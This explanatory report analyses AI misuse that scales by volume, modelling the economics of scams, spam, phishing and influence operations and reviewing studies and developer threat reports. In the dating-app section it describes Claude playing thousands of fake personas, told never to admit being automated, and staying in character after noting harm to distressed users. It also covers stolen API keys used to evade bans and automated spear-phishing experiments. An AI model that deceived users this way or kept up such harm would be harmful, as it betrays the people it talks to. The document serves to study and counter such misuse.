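# AI misuse that scales by volume: scams, influence operations, spam and routine cyberattacks

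## What does it mean for AI misuse to scale by volume?

Some misuse of artificial intelligence is dangerous because of its volume, unlike misuse whose danger lies in a single act that takes great skill. The high-volume kind consists of familiar scams, propaganda, spam and computer break-ins, repeated more often and in more languages. The tools are mostly large language models, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that write text and computer code on request.

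A small team of experts might spend months getting into the network of a single government ministry. They study its staff, find a software flaw that nobody has reported, and write a program for that one job. Someone else might send a hundred thousand dull text messages about an unpaid parcel fee, which almost everyone deletes. Testing a model on the hardest step of the ministry attack reveals very little about the parcel scam, because the scam has no hard step. The parcel messages can still do more damage in total if enough of them are sent.

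Volume misuse is harmful use of AI whose total damage comes from the number of attempts rather than the skill of any one. The parcel messages are an example when they involve AI. Sophistication is how much an attack depends on rare skill, novel technique or long planning.

### Volume and sophistication are separate axes

The scale of an attack and the skill behind it can vary independently. Besides crude mass attacks and careful expert attacks on a few targets, there are also skilled attacks on many targets and crude attacks on a few.

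| | Few attempts | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Low sophistication** | One fraudster emails one company's accounts department, posing as its chief executive | A hundred thousand parcel-fee texts |
| **High sophistication** | Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges | A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker |

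Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew a similar map with a different second axis in *Types of Attack* (2012), the source of the Stuxnet and worm examples. He plotted the attacker's skill against how closely the attacker targets a particular victim. In 2012 targeting was a fair stand-in for volume, since learning about a victim took somebody's time and nobody could do it for a hundred thousand people. A model that can look up each recipient and write to them by name would break that link, because an attacker could then send a hundred thousand personal messages.

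Sophistication, as defined here, is a property of the attack rather than the attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) likewise grades operations, from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority work of the most capable states). But under this definition, if a model supplies a skill that used to be rare, an attack that needs that skill becomes less sophisticated even though it is technically unchanged, and many more people can then repeat it. A shift on one axis can therefore cause a shift on the other, even though an attack's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

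A productivity gain means that AI lets an attacker do a known harmful task faster, more cheaply or more often, without making a new kind of attack possible. Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines uplift in nearly the same way in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

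A productivity gain need not produce much uplift. Suppose a gang writes its messages ten times faster but still relies on the same four people to move stolen money between bank accounts. Moving the money is then the bottleneck, the stage that limits total output when the other stages speed up, so faster writing helps the gang very little. But if writing had been the bottleneck, the same tool could let the gang do several times the harm without teaching it anything new. So even if AI has so far brought existing actors only productivity gains rather than novel attacks, as is commonly claimed, the harm could still be large.

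### What the harm adds up to

The total can be set out as simple accounting:

**total harm = attempts × conversion rate × loss per success + costs to people not deceived**

The conversion rate is the share of attempts that end in a payment, a stolen credential or another success. The following figures are invented to show how the terms combine. If one in ten thousand of the parcel texts works and each victim loses $2,000, a batch of a hundred thousand texts produces ten victims and $20,000 in losses. If the ministry team has a one-in-five chance of doing $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $200,000. The sender of the texts can match that by sending ten batches, which takes no more skill than sending one.

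The last term covers everyone else. If the other 99,990 recipients each spend ten seconds on the message, they lose about 278 hours in total. The term also includes the filters that phone companies pay for, the staff who check suspicious invoices, and the real parcel notices that people now ignore. It is the hardest term to estimate because people don't usually file police reports about messages they delete.

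Murray and colleagues estimate cybercrime by multiplying almost the same factors: the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. "Attempts" in the formula above is the product of their first two factors, a useful split because AI might bring in new offenders or make existing ones busier. They also divide uplift along these lines. Volume uplift is the ratio of total attempts with AI to total attempts without it, and efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the probability of success. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. Their model has no separate term for people who were never fooled, though they note that the cost of defence may rise with volume. Their inputs are themselves estimates, made by nine security experts for one scenario and by a language model playing the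 part of experts for the rest, so only the vocabulary carries over here.

The terms affect one another. People who receive many fake parcel texts learn to distrust parcel texts. If attempts rise tenfold and the conversion rate falls to a tenth, direct losses stay the same, but the burden on people who aren't deceived rises roughly tenfold.

Repeated attempts on one target raise a different problem, which Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works through. Identical attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because whatever stopped the first one stops the rest. Lohn asks what would happen if each attempt were different. If a target has *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, and *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is

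*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

If three defences each fail one time in ten, a single attempt gets through all three with probability 0.001. A thousand copies of that attempt have about the same chance as one, but with a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 63%. Real attempts will fall somewhere between those extremes, and Lohn's equations are a model that isn't based on data from real break-ins. Still, they suggest that AI could help attackers by making attempts differ from one another, even without increasing their number. In the parcel text example, a phone company that recognises one text can block the other 99,999 unless each is worded differently.

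### Which terms AI could change

Sending messages was cheap long before language models. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from non-scalable attacks, which need some effort for each person. Threatpost's report on his talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example of phishing, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million of them takes barely more time and money than sending five million, so the marginal cost, what one more attempt costs the attacker, was already close to zero.

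If AI only made bulk email cheaper, it would hardly matter. But it could also turn some of what Herley calls non-scalable attacks, which take separate effort for each target, into scalable ones.

Text and translation are the simplest case. A scammer who writes poor English can already send a million messages, but the mistakes reveal some of them as scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write opening messages that might be more engaging and sound less like a non-native speaker. Better wording would raise the conversion rate. Translation also increases the number of attempts, because senders can target countries where they don't speak the language.

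Conversation used to require human effort for every target. A romance scam can take weeks of chat before any money moves, and one person can keep up only so many chats. Many people who reply will also never pay. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* treats those people as false positives and argues that an absurd opening story helps the scammer by driving them off early. If a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, chatting with people who will never pay takes the scammer much less effort, so there is less reason to drive them off. Anthropic describes a dating-app company that used Claude this way, to run thousands of invented personas.

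Agents are models connected to tools so that they can carry out a series of steps themselves, such as searching for targets, running commands, sending messages and reading the replies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a halfway stage, in which the operators of fake social media accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins and manage interactions across several platforms. People still ran the operation, but software did the repetitive clicking. Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", which is consistent with the formula, since an agent can multiply attempts without changing the loss per success.

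The number of attackers could grow too. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), practitioners who police online platforms predicted that generative AI would bring in new attackers, as ready-made scam toolkits did before it.

AI could raise or lower the average loss per successful attack. Help with research might lead attackers to richer victims, which would raise it. Cheaper attempts might also make it profitable to target people with very little money, which would lower the average loss while increasing the number of victims. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that attackers who want money have finite gains and non-zero costs, and must expect a profit. AI does not remove this constraint. How many more people become worth attacking as attempts get cheaper depends on where attackers break even.

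### Four families of harm

Scams trick people into paying or giving up something that can be turned into money. They may start with a text message, a fake job offer or an advertisement. The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts scams in a wider category with cheating, blackmail and targeted manipulation, so figures for "AI fraud" from different sources may cover different things.

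An influence operation is a deceptive, usually covert effort to shift public opinion or behaviour. Anthropic's cases include a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news websites for paying clients. The formula fits influence operations badly because a "success" would be a changed opinion or vote, and nobody has a good estimate of what either is worth.

Spam is unwanted material sent in bulk, whether or not it fools anyone. It includes junk email, junk comments, and worthless submissions to people who have to read whatever they receive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traced comments of this kind to an operation apparently in the Philippines. Nearly all the harm from spam can fall on people it doesn't deceive.

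Routine cyberattacks are break-ins that use known methods, such as stolen passwords, outdated software and phishing. They overlap with scams, because a phishing message may be the whole crime or only the first step in a break-in.

### Three kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence observes a different part of the formula.

A threat-intelligence report is a developer's or security team's published account of misuse it found and stopped. These reports are valuable because developers can read what the attacker asked for and what the model produced. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, found through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Developers have a harder time seeing what happens afterwards. Anthropic writes that it can't follow an influence operation once it is live, so it turns to outside research and grades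 the result on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps. One developer may therefore see only part of an operation, and it will see none of it if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

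Crime and fraud statistics from police forces, consumer agencies and banks record complaints and money lost, which is close to the product of the first three terms. These organizations rarely know how many attempts led to the losses, and a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the message. Murray and colleagues ran into these gaps when they looked for baseline figures on cyberattacks. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Companies can report only the attacks they noticed, and may keep quiet about those to protect their reputations. Recorded losses can therefore rise without any use of AI, because of more crime, more reporting or a few very large cases.

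Controlled experiments are the only one of the three that can observe uplift directly, because researchers can run the same task with and without AI, though not every test makes that comparison. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) pairs three kinds of fraud, including romance scams and chief executive impersonation, with three types of offender, starting with a lone criminal who has few technical skills. The nine resulting scenarios involve no victims and test how much a model's information might help each offender at each stage of the crime. Experiments that send persuasive or deceptive messages to volunteers come closer to measuring a conversion rate, but the researcher decides how many messages to send, so they cannot show whether criminals with the same tool would send more.

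## How does a cheaper attempt change how much abuse pays?

An attacker who wants money will keep making attempts only while the average attempt brings in more than it costs. For a single attempt,

**expected profit = conversion rate × gain − marginal cost**

The gain is what the attacker keeps from one success. It is often less than the victim loses, because whoever moves the money takes a cut.

In a weaker parcel scam than the earlier one, again with invented figures, one message in 100,000 works and each success brings in $500, so a message brings in half a cent on average. If each message costs one cent to send, the sender loses $5,000 on every million. If it costs a tenth of a cent, a million messages cost $1,000 and bring in $5,000 from ten victims, for a profit of $4,000. The scam becomes profitable only because sending costs less, without the message becoming more convincing or the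 recipients more gullible.

A second tenfold cut in cost adds much less profit. At a hundredth of a cent per message, the sender earns $4,900 per million messages instead of $4,000, from the same ten victims. A falling cost matters most when it crosses the break-even point, which is half a cent here. Below that point, it mostly increases the profit on messages that were already worth sending.

Real targets differ in how likely they are to fall for a scam, though, and cheaper messages also make the less likely ones worth contacting. Suppose the sender can tell three groups apart. The first has 100,000 people, of whom one in 10,000 will fall for the scam. The second has a million people and a rate of one in 100,000, and the third has ten million and a rate of one in a million. Each group therefore contains ten victims, each worth $500 to the sender.

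| Cost per message | Groups worth messaging | Messages sent | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | First | 100,000 | 10 | $4,000 |
| 0.1 cent | First and second | 1.1 million | 20 | $8,900 |
| 0.01 cent | All three | 11.1 million | 30 | $13,890 |

The number of victims triples while the number of messages goes up more than a hundredfold. The exact ratio depends on the made-up groups, but something like it will happen wherever attackers start with their most likely victims and then move on to less likely ones. For a sender who can't tell the groups apart, it isn't worth messaging anybody at one cent a message, but it is worth messaging all 11.1 million people at a tenth of a cent.

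### What spam earned when somebody measured it

For a long time nobody outside the spam business knew its conversion rate. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it by taking over part of someone else's spam operation. The more obvious method was to set up a shop, advertise it by spam and count the sales, but that would have been illegal and unpleasant.

The operation was Storm, a botnet, meaning a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Storm's operators used a layer of relay machines to pass orders to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of those relays and altered the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless websites they had set up. The same people received the same amount of spam as before.

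One website copied an online pharmacy that mostly sold "male-enhancement" drugs. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but they got an error message when they clicked to check out. The researchers counted each of these attempts as a sale. The other website imitated the electronic-postcard page that Storm used to spread itself. It offered a harmless program that reported back when somebody ran it, and the researchers counted each report as an infection. Two campaigns, one timed for April Fool's Day, sent people to the postcard site.

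| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Addresses per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. Spam filters then caught nearly all of those, at least at the large providers. About seven in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' own Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, and none of those sent to their Hotmail accounts did. The offer also mattered, since about one visitor in twelve ran the free postcard program, while only one in 376 tried to buy pills.

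The 28 purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, or less than $8 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues cite a going rate of just under $80 per million for hiring someone to send spam, so the run would have cost more than $25,000. Pharmacies of this kind also seemed to keep about half of each sale. On those figures, the price of delivery would have had to fall twentyfold before hiring a sender became profitable.

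Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers' best guess was that its operators were advertising for themselves and paid nobody for delivery. Their main expense would then have been building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers estimated would cost about as much as two or three good programmers. If the researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the network, as they estimated, the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day, or perhaps $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending, before the pharmacy's share.

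The large extrapolations are based on 28 shopping carts, and nobody knows whether those 28 people had working credit cards. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates to justify assumptions about anything else. Conversion rates vary widely, and their paper mentions a newspaper's account of a spammer in 2003 who sold a herbal stimulant to about one recipient in 2,800, more than four thousand times the rate for Storm's pharmacy. But the structure of the business, in which most of the cost came before the first message, does carry over to other kinds of abuse.

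Spammers could already reword emails automatically in 2008. Storm's software assembled each email from templates and word lists so that no two would look alike to filters. A language model can vary the text far more.

### Who pays for the messages that fail

The profit formula leaves out the time of the people at the 12.4 million addresses emailed for each sale of pills, because the sender doesn't pay for it. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that American firms and consumers were losing almost $20 billion a year to spam, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. The revenue estimate drew on the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spam operations.

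Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Rao and Reiley call their figure an externality ratio. An earlier version, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), put the ratio at three times that of car theft and at least a hundred times that of pollution from cars. It also compared the $100 with a dollar of the spammer's profit, which is what remains of revenue after expenses. The published comparison with revenue is the one to use.

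That ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so adding other countries' costs would raise it. However, the $20 billion figure is well below the $50 billion that other writers often cited. Rao and Reiley add that the damage would have been much greater if companies hadn't already spent heavily on filtering.

The ratio is also an average over all the spam sent at the time. It doesn't measure what an extra dollar of spam revenue costs, because an existing filter may stop twice as many messages for little more money. It also doesn't apply directly to scams, where the sender's revenue is itself a loss to the victim.

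Without any filters, a million texts from the feeble parcel scam earn the sender $4,000 and waste about $42,000 of recipients' time, assuming ten seconds per recipient at $15 an hour. A sender who had to pay for that time would never send the messages. Because the sender doesn't, the scam is profitable whenever a text costs less than 0.4 cents to send.

### Why a scammer might prefer an absurd story

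Unlike the parcel scam, which ends when somebody types in a card number, the classic "Nigerian" email only starts a conversation. The scammer offers a share of a fortune stuck in a bank, asks for a modest fee to release it, and then has to keep replying to everyone who answers.

Herley treats the scammer as running a screening test, in which the false positives are people who reply but never pay. The first email does some of the screening, because who replies depends on its story.

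In an invented case, two versions of the email each go to a million people. A person handles each reply, at a labour cost of $30.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Repliers who will pay $2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Income | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of follow-up | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit | −$10,000 | $7,000 |

With the plausible story, the scammer finds twice as many victims but loses money, because he also spends time on 990 people who don't pay. The absurd story drives away half of the people who would have paid and nearly all of those who wouldn't. Herley, quoted in Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, makes the same point that a less outlandish email would almost certainly bring more replies, including more from people worth pursuing, but less profit overall.

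The general version takes a little algebra. Let *d* be the share of the population who would pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing somebody who won't pay. A scammer who pursues a share *t* of the payers and a share *f* of everyone else earns, per person in the population,

*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

A more plausible story raises *t* and *f* together. Making the story more plausible is worthwhile as long as

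(rise in *t*) ÷ (rise in *f*) > [(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*] × [*C* ÷ *G*]

Herley uses a graph of *t* against *f*, called a receiver operating characteristic curve. The scammer should stop where the curve's slope equals the right-hand side of the inequality.

If one person in a thousand would pay, and a wasted conversation costs a hundredth of what a victim brings in, the right-hand side is about 10. A better story must then attract ten extra percentage points of payers for every extra point of non-payers. If only one person in ten thousand would pay, the required figure is about 100, and hardly any story sorts people that well. The scammer has to settle for a small group of unusually promising repliers and ignore the other potential victims. Herley therefore finds that, as victims get rarer, the share of them worth attacking falls dramatically.

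Herley models what would pay, but this doesn't establish that scammers chose their stories to filter out skeptical recipients. Some may simply have written the best email they could. Once good writing is free, scammers who only lacked English should switch to a better story at once, while those who needed the filter should keep the silly story until the follow-up gets cheaper too.

### When a model does the follow-up

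In the inequality, the cost of a wasted conversation and the rarity of victims multiply the same ratio. Cutting that cost tenfold therefore has almost the same effect on where the scammer should stop as making victims ten times more common. The size of the effect depends on how much a model cuts the cost.

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter, on average, than an English word. Token prices for a given quality of output have fallen sharply since 2023. A price of $1 per million tokens is a convenient illustration, but actual prices vary widely between models, and output usually costs more than input.

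At that price, writing a fresh 200-token email costs a fiftieth of a cent, or $200 per million emails. That is more than twice the going rate for delivery that Kanich and colleagues cite, and Storm's pharmacy spam earned less than $8 per million emails. A pharmacy spammer couldn't afford to have a model write every message unless the better text raised sales enormously. It would be cheaper to have a model write one good template and use ordinary software to fill in the blanks.

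Long chats are expensive relative to their length because a model typically has to read the conversation so far each time it replies. A chat of 400 messages, half from the victim and half from the model, at 50 tokens each, is only 20,000 tokens long. But over its 200 replies the model reads about two million tokens, and the total bill is about $2. A conversation that lasts twice as long costs about four times as much. Discounts for repeated text and the use of summaries can reduce the bill.

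So $2 per reply is a high estimate, because most of the thousand people who answered the plausible email would drop out long before message 400. At that price, the plausible story now makes $18,000 and the absurd one $9,800. Switching to the plausible story therefore makes the scammer more money, and it raises the number of victims per million emails from five to ten. In this example, the plausible story becomes the more profitable one once follow-up costs less than about $11 a reply. Any further fall in the price of models raises the scammer's profit but doesn't change the choice of story.

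The model doesn't have to be as good at this as a person. If it landed only half the victims a human scammer would, the plausible story would still make $8,000, against $7,000 for the human with the absurd one. The two would make the same amount if the model succeeded about 45% as often as the human. How well models do in practice has to be measured by experiment.

Cheaper conversation also changes who is worth answering. If a reply costs $30 and a victim brings in $2,000, the scammer should answer only people with at least a one-in-67 chance of paying. If a reply costs $2, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. The scammer can also sort people later, by letting a model chat with everyone who responds and bringing in a human for the few who look ready to pay, so the first email no longer has to repel doubtful people.

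### Why cheap tokens need not mean cheap tasks

What matters to an attacker is the price of a finished job, such as a conversation that ends in a payment or a break-in that yields data. That price is roughly

**cost per completed task = tokens per try × price per token ÷ chance that a try succeeds**

A lower token price reduces the cost of an attempt only if the other two terms stay the same, and often they don't. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that text. Agents use even more tokens because they read web pages or program output at every step and try again when something fails. If the token price halves but an attacker switches to a method that uses ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs five times as much.

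A model that is more expensive per try can cost less per completed job if it succeeds more often. Suppose a small model costs ten cents a try and finishes the job one time in ten, while a larger one costs fifty cents and finishes nine times in ten. A completed job costs $1 with the small model and about 56 cents with the large one. This assumes that a failed try does the attacker no other damage, but it may well do some, since a clumsy try can alert the target or get an account banned.

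Some attackers don't pay the listed price because they use stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic describes a campaign by a single French-speaking hacktivist that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Stolen keys also make the attacker's traffic look like the owner's. Storm did much the same with other people's computers.

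Even so, using stolen access takes work, because somebody has to find the keys and replace them as owners cancel them. Anthropic also reports a resale market, so a criminal who uses up a stolen key gives up the money it would have sold for. That market suggests that criminals will still pay for access to good models. It doesn't show that the official price deters them, because they may also buy stolen keys to get around bans.

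### The targets that used to be too small

The cost of an attempt could fall much further for non-scalable attacks than for bulk email. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to computer intrusions in its September 2026 report. When agents do more of the work, an attack takes less labour and skill, while the potential payoff stays largely the same. Anthropic concludes that once-marginal targets become worth attacking, and that attackers will move towards running more operations with less human attention to each.

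Under the profit formula, an attempt breaks even when the gain from a success equals the marginal cost divided by the conversion rate. Suppose an attempted break-in takes $5,000 of skilled labour and one attempt in ten ends in a payment. The attacker then needs at least $50,000 from each success, which rules out most small businesses. If agents bring the cost down to $200, a payment of $2,000 is enough, and a dentist's office becomes worth attacking. These figures are invented, but the break-even threshold falls in proportion to the cost whatever the starting point.

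Upfront costs also matter, as they did for Storm. If a gang spends $200,000 on tools and makes $4,000 per million messages, it must send 50 million messages to break even. If the tools cost $20,000, it needs to send only five million. By lowering the cost of tools, AI that writes software can make abuse profitable for smaller gangs even where the cost per message doesn't change.

One of Anthropic's cases comes close to the pattern it describes. A Russian-speaking criminal group found a method that worked against one AI company, then tried similar techniques on about thirty in roughly four days, with slight changes to suit each one. Making such changes used to take a specialist's time at every target. The group said it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every route it tried failed.

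The cases are at most suggestive evidence for the economic claim. Anthropic picked them because they were notable and says that they aren't typical misuse. It publishes no financial records from attackers, so nobody can check how far costs fell or whether the new targets paid. The assumption that payoffs stay the same may also become less accurate as more attackers act on it. If ten gangs extort the same kind of small firm, they will find that some firms have already been robbed and others have better defenses. Stolen data also sells for less when there is more of it for sale.

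The remaining human labour also limits how cheap an attack can get. According to Anthropic, people still do much of the work of choosing targets, reviewing the results and turning them into money. If that work costs $100 an hour and each successful break-in takes five hours, a victim who can pay only $400 isn't worth attacking, even if the model is free.

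## How much of a scam can AI now carry out?

AI can write almost every message in a scam, and at least one network of dating apps has used it to chat with thousands of people automatically. Scam gangs still rely on people to make live video calls, handle the largest payments and move the money.

OpenAI describes scams in three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, the zing stirs up a feeling, such as attraction or fear, that makes the target easier to manipulate, and the sting takes the money. Before the ping, the scammer has to find a target. A fake parcel notice goes through all three stages in one text, while a romance scam can spend months on the zing. Quick scams seem to be more common, since nearly two-thirds of victims pay within 24 hours of first contact, according to a Bloomberg News report summarised in PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes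 $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026).

### Finding targets and writing to them

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, so it takes research as well as writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do both. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They sent phishing emails instead and counted how many people clicked the link.

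| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam with a slight university flavour | 12% |
| Human experts | One expert-written email for the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Automated with a human check | The same, with corrections where a person saw the need | 56% |

In the two automated groups, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned into an email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people, and only 4% described somebody else. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person, mostly for research. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that costs $17 per person, more than 400 times the automated version's cost of about four cents.

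The experts and the model both reached 54%, but they did different jobs. The experts wrote one email inviting people to join a research project open to all disciplines, a pitch that suited a group of students and researchers. Even if that email took half an hour to write, the labour would cost only about 60 cents per recipient, so automation saves much less when one message suits everybody. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, but they didn't test that.

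Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be from 35% to 70%. The volunteers had told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made it easy for the agent to find the right person. A scammer with only a list of email addresses would find this harder. But 41 of the 101 volunteers neither clicked nor claimed their reward for taking part within a week. Some of them may never have opened the email, in which case the click rate among people who read it was higher.

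Later studies don't settle how well this works outside a university. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. That is far below 54%, but the two studies' volunteers differed too much for the gap to show that older people are harder to fool. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a model wrote emails using people's public social media posts, and participants rated the emails as realistic and not very suspicious. Across 35 of these emails, the ones that seemed more personal also seemed less suspicious. Heiding and colleagues similarly found that about 40% of the people in the automated groups who explained their choice said personal details made them trust the email. But participants rating emails in a study pay them more attention than people clearing an inbox at work.

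Scammers can find victims through an advertising platform instead of researching people one by one. The scammers behind a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. ChatGPT wrote the adverts, but OpenAI thinks the targeting did much to bring in replies. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also describes investment scammers, very likely from Nigeria, who asked ChatGPT how to use adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America. Another group, likely based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. In all of these cases, AI provided words or advice, and older systems delivered the messages.

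### Fake websites to link to

Scammers send many first messages only to get somebody onto a fake website, such as a copy of a bank's login page. AI app builders can make one from a short description, and some host it for free. ZeroFox, a security company, found 10,600 phishing pages on the free tiers of nine app builders and developer platforms, more than four times as many as two years earlier, according to PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg.

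This is decent evidence that criminals are using these platforms more. It is weaker evidence that AI has increased phishing, because some of the pages may have replaced ones that criminals would have hosted elsewhere. The platforms may also have more users of every kind than two years earlier. Nor does the evidence show how many people were fooled, since a page may fool hundreds or none.

Other counts are mixed. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* (2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, classified 37,447 of 413,524 AI-generated websites as malicious, or about 9%. But Zscaler also saw phishing activity fall by roughly 20% in 2024 and again in 2025, which would leave it about a third below its 2023 level. Zscaler, which sells protection against targeted phishing campaigns, also saw more of them, so it doesn't conclude that phishing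 has become less dangerous.

Most phishing pages aren't on free hosting. According to TechRadar's *Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026* (2026), the security company Netcraft found almost 40,000 phishing addresses connected to American financial services in six months, and 12.6% of them used free developer or app hosting. It is also hard to infer the number of attackers from the number of addresses, because a single cluster of 16 domain names in Netcraft's data produced 585 addresses impersonating 41 financial brands.

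Websites were already cheap for some scammers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked inside scam gangs. One had heard that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. Saving that $200 with AI would matter little to a gang that takes tens of thousands of dollars from one victim, but it would matter more to a beginner or to someone who needs hundreds of disposable pages.

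### A dating network with 4,700 invented people

A China-based app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, automated most of the conversation as well. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, about 94 per person, or six or seven a day.

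The apps targeted users in the United States, who swiped through a feed of profiles. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people, with nothing to tell them apart. Users had a limited allowance for matching and messaging, and bought more with in-app coins. Claude took each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The studio instructed it to deflect requests for photos or video calls and never admit to being automated. The studio's other software invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

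The real people were gig workers, hired mainly to make the apps look genuine by doing what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media. If no worker was free, the software could play a recorded video. When messaging users, the workers mostly tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

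Matching Claude's output would take roughly 117 people, each sending a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day, every day. An average chat would cost about 45 cents, and all 25,000 chats around $11,000, assuming that users wrote about as many messages as Claude did, each message was 50 tokens long and tokens cost $1 per million. The studio's real bill is unknown, since prices vary and it got its access through resellers.

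The harm is also unknown, because Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent. An average of 94 messages per person could come from a small group who chatted for hours and a much larger group who left after a few lines.

A single chat contained no sign of the business behind it, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app and the payments happened elsewhere. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

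An earlier case involved much less automation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers, which wrote messages for them and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Those scammers still had to run the conversations themselves. GTG-15001 used no new method for misusing a model, according to Anthropic, but it operated on a much larger scale.

### What scam compounds use AI for

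Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia run a slower kind of romance scam, known as romance-baiting. They spend weeks or months winning someone's trust by text, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many of the people who send the texts are trafficking victims, forced to work in compounds under threat of violence.

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders. Most of them (115) were low-level scammers, mainly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 held more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers used insiders' accounts, floor plans and staffing data to map one division in Myanmar that had about 300 staff. In that division, 87% of staff worked on first contact and trust-building, nearly all of it scripted text conversation. The remaining 13% did everything else, including taking the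 money. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87% as the share of labour that AI could readily replace, but the figure comes from a single division.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages and suggest replies to victims, then copied the results into the chat by hand. Fewer than 35% described trying to automate more, such as by having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

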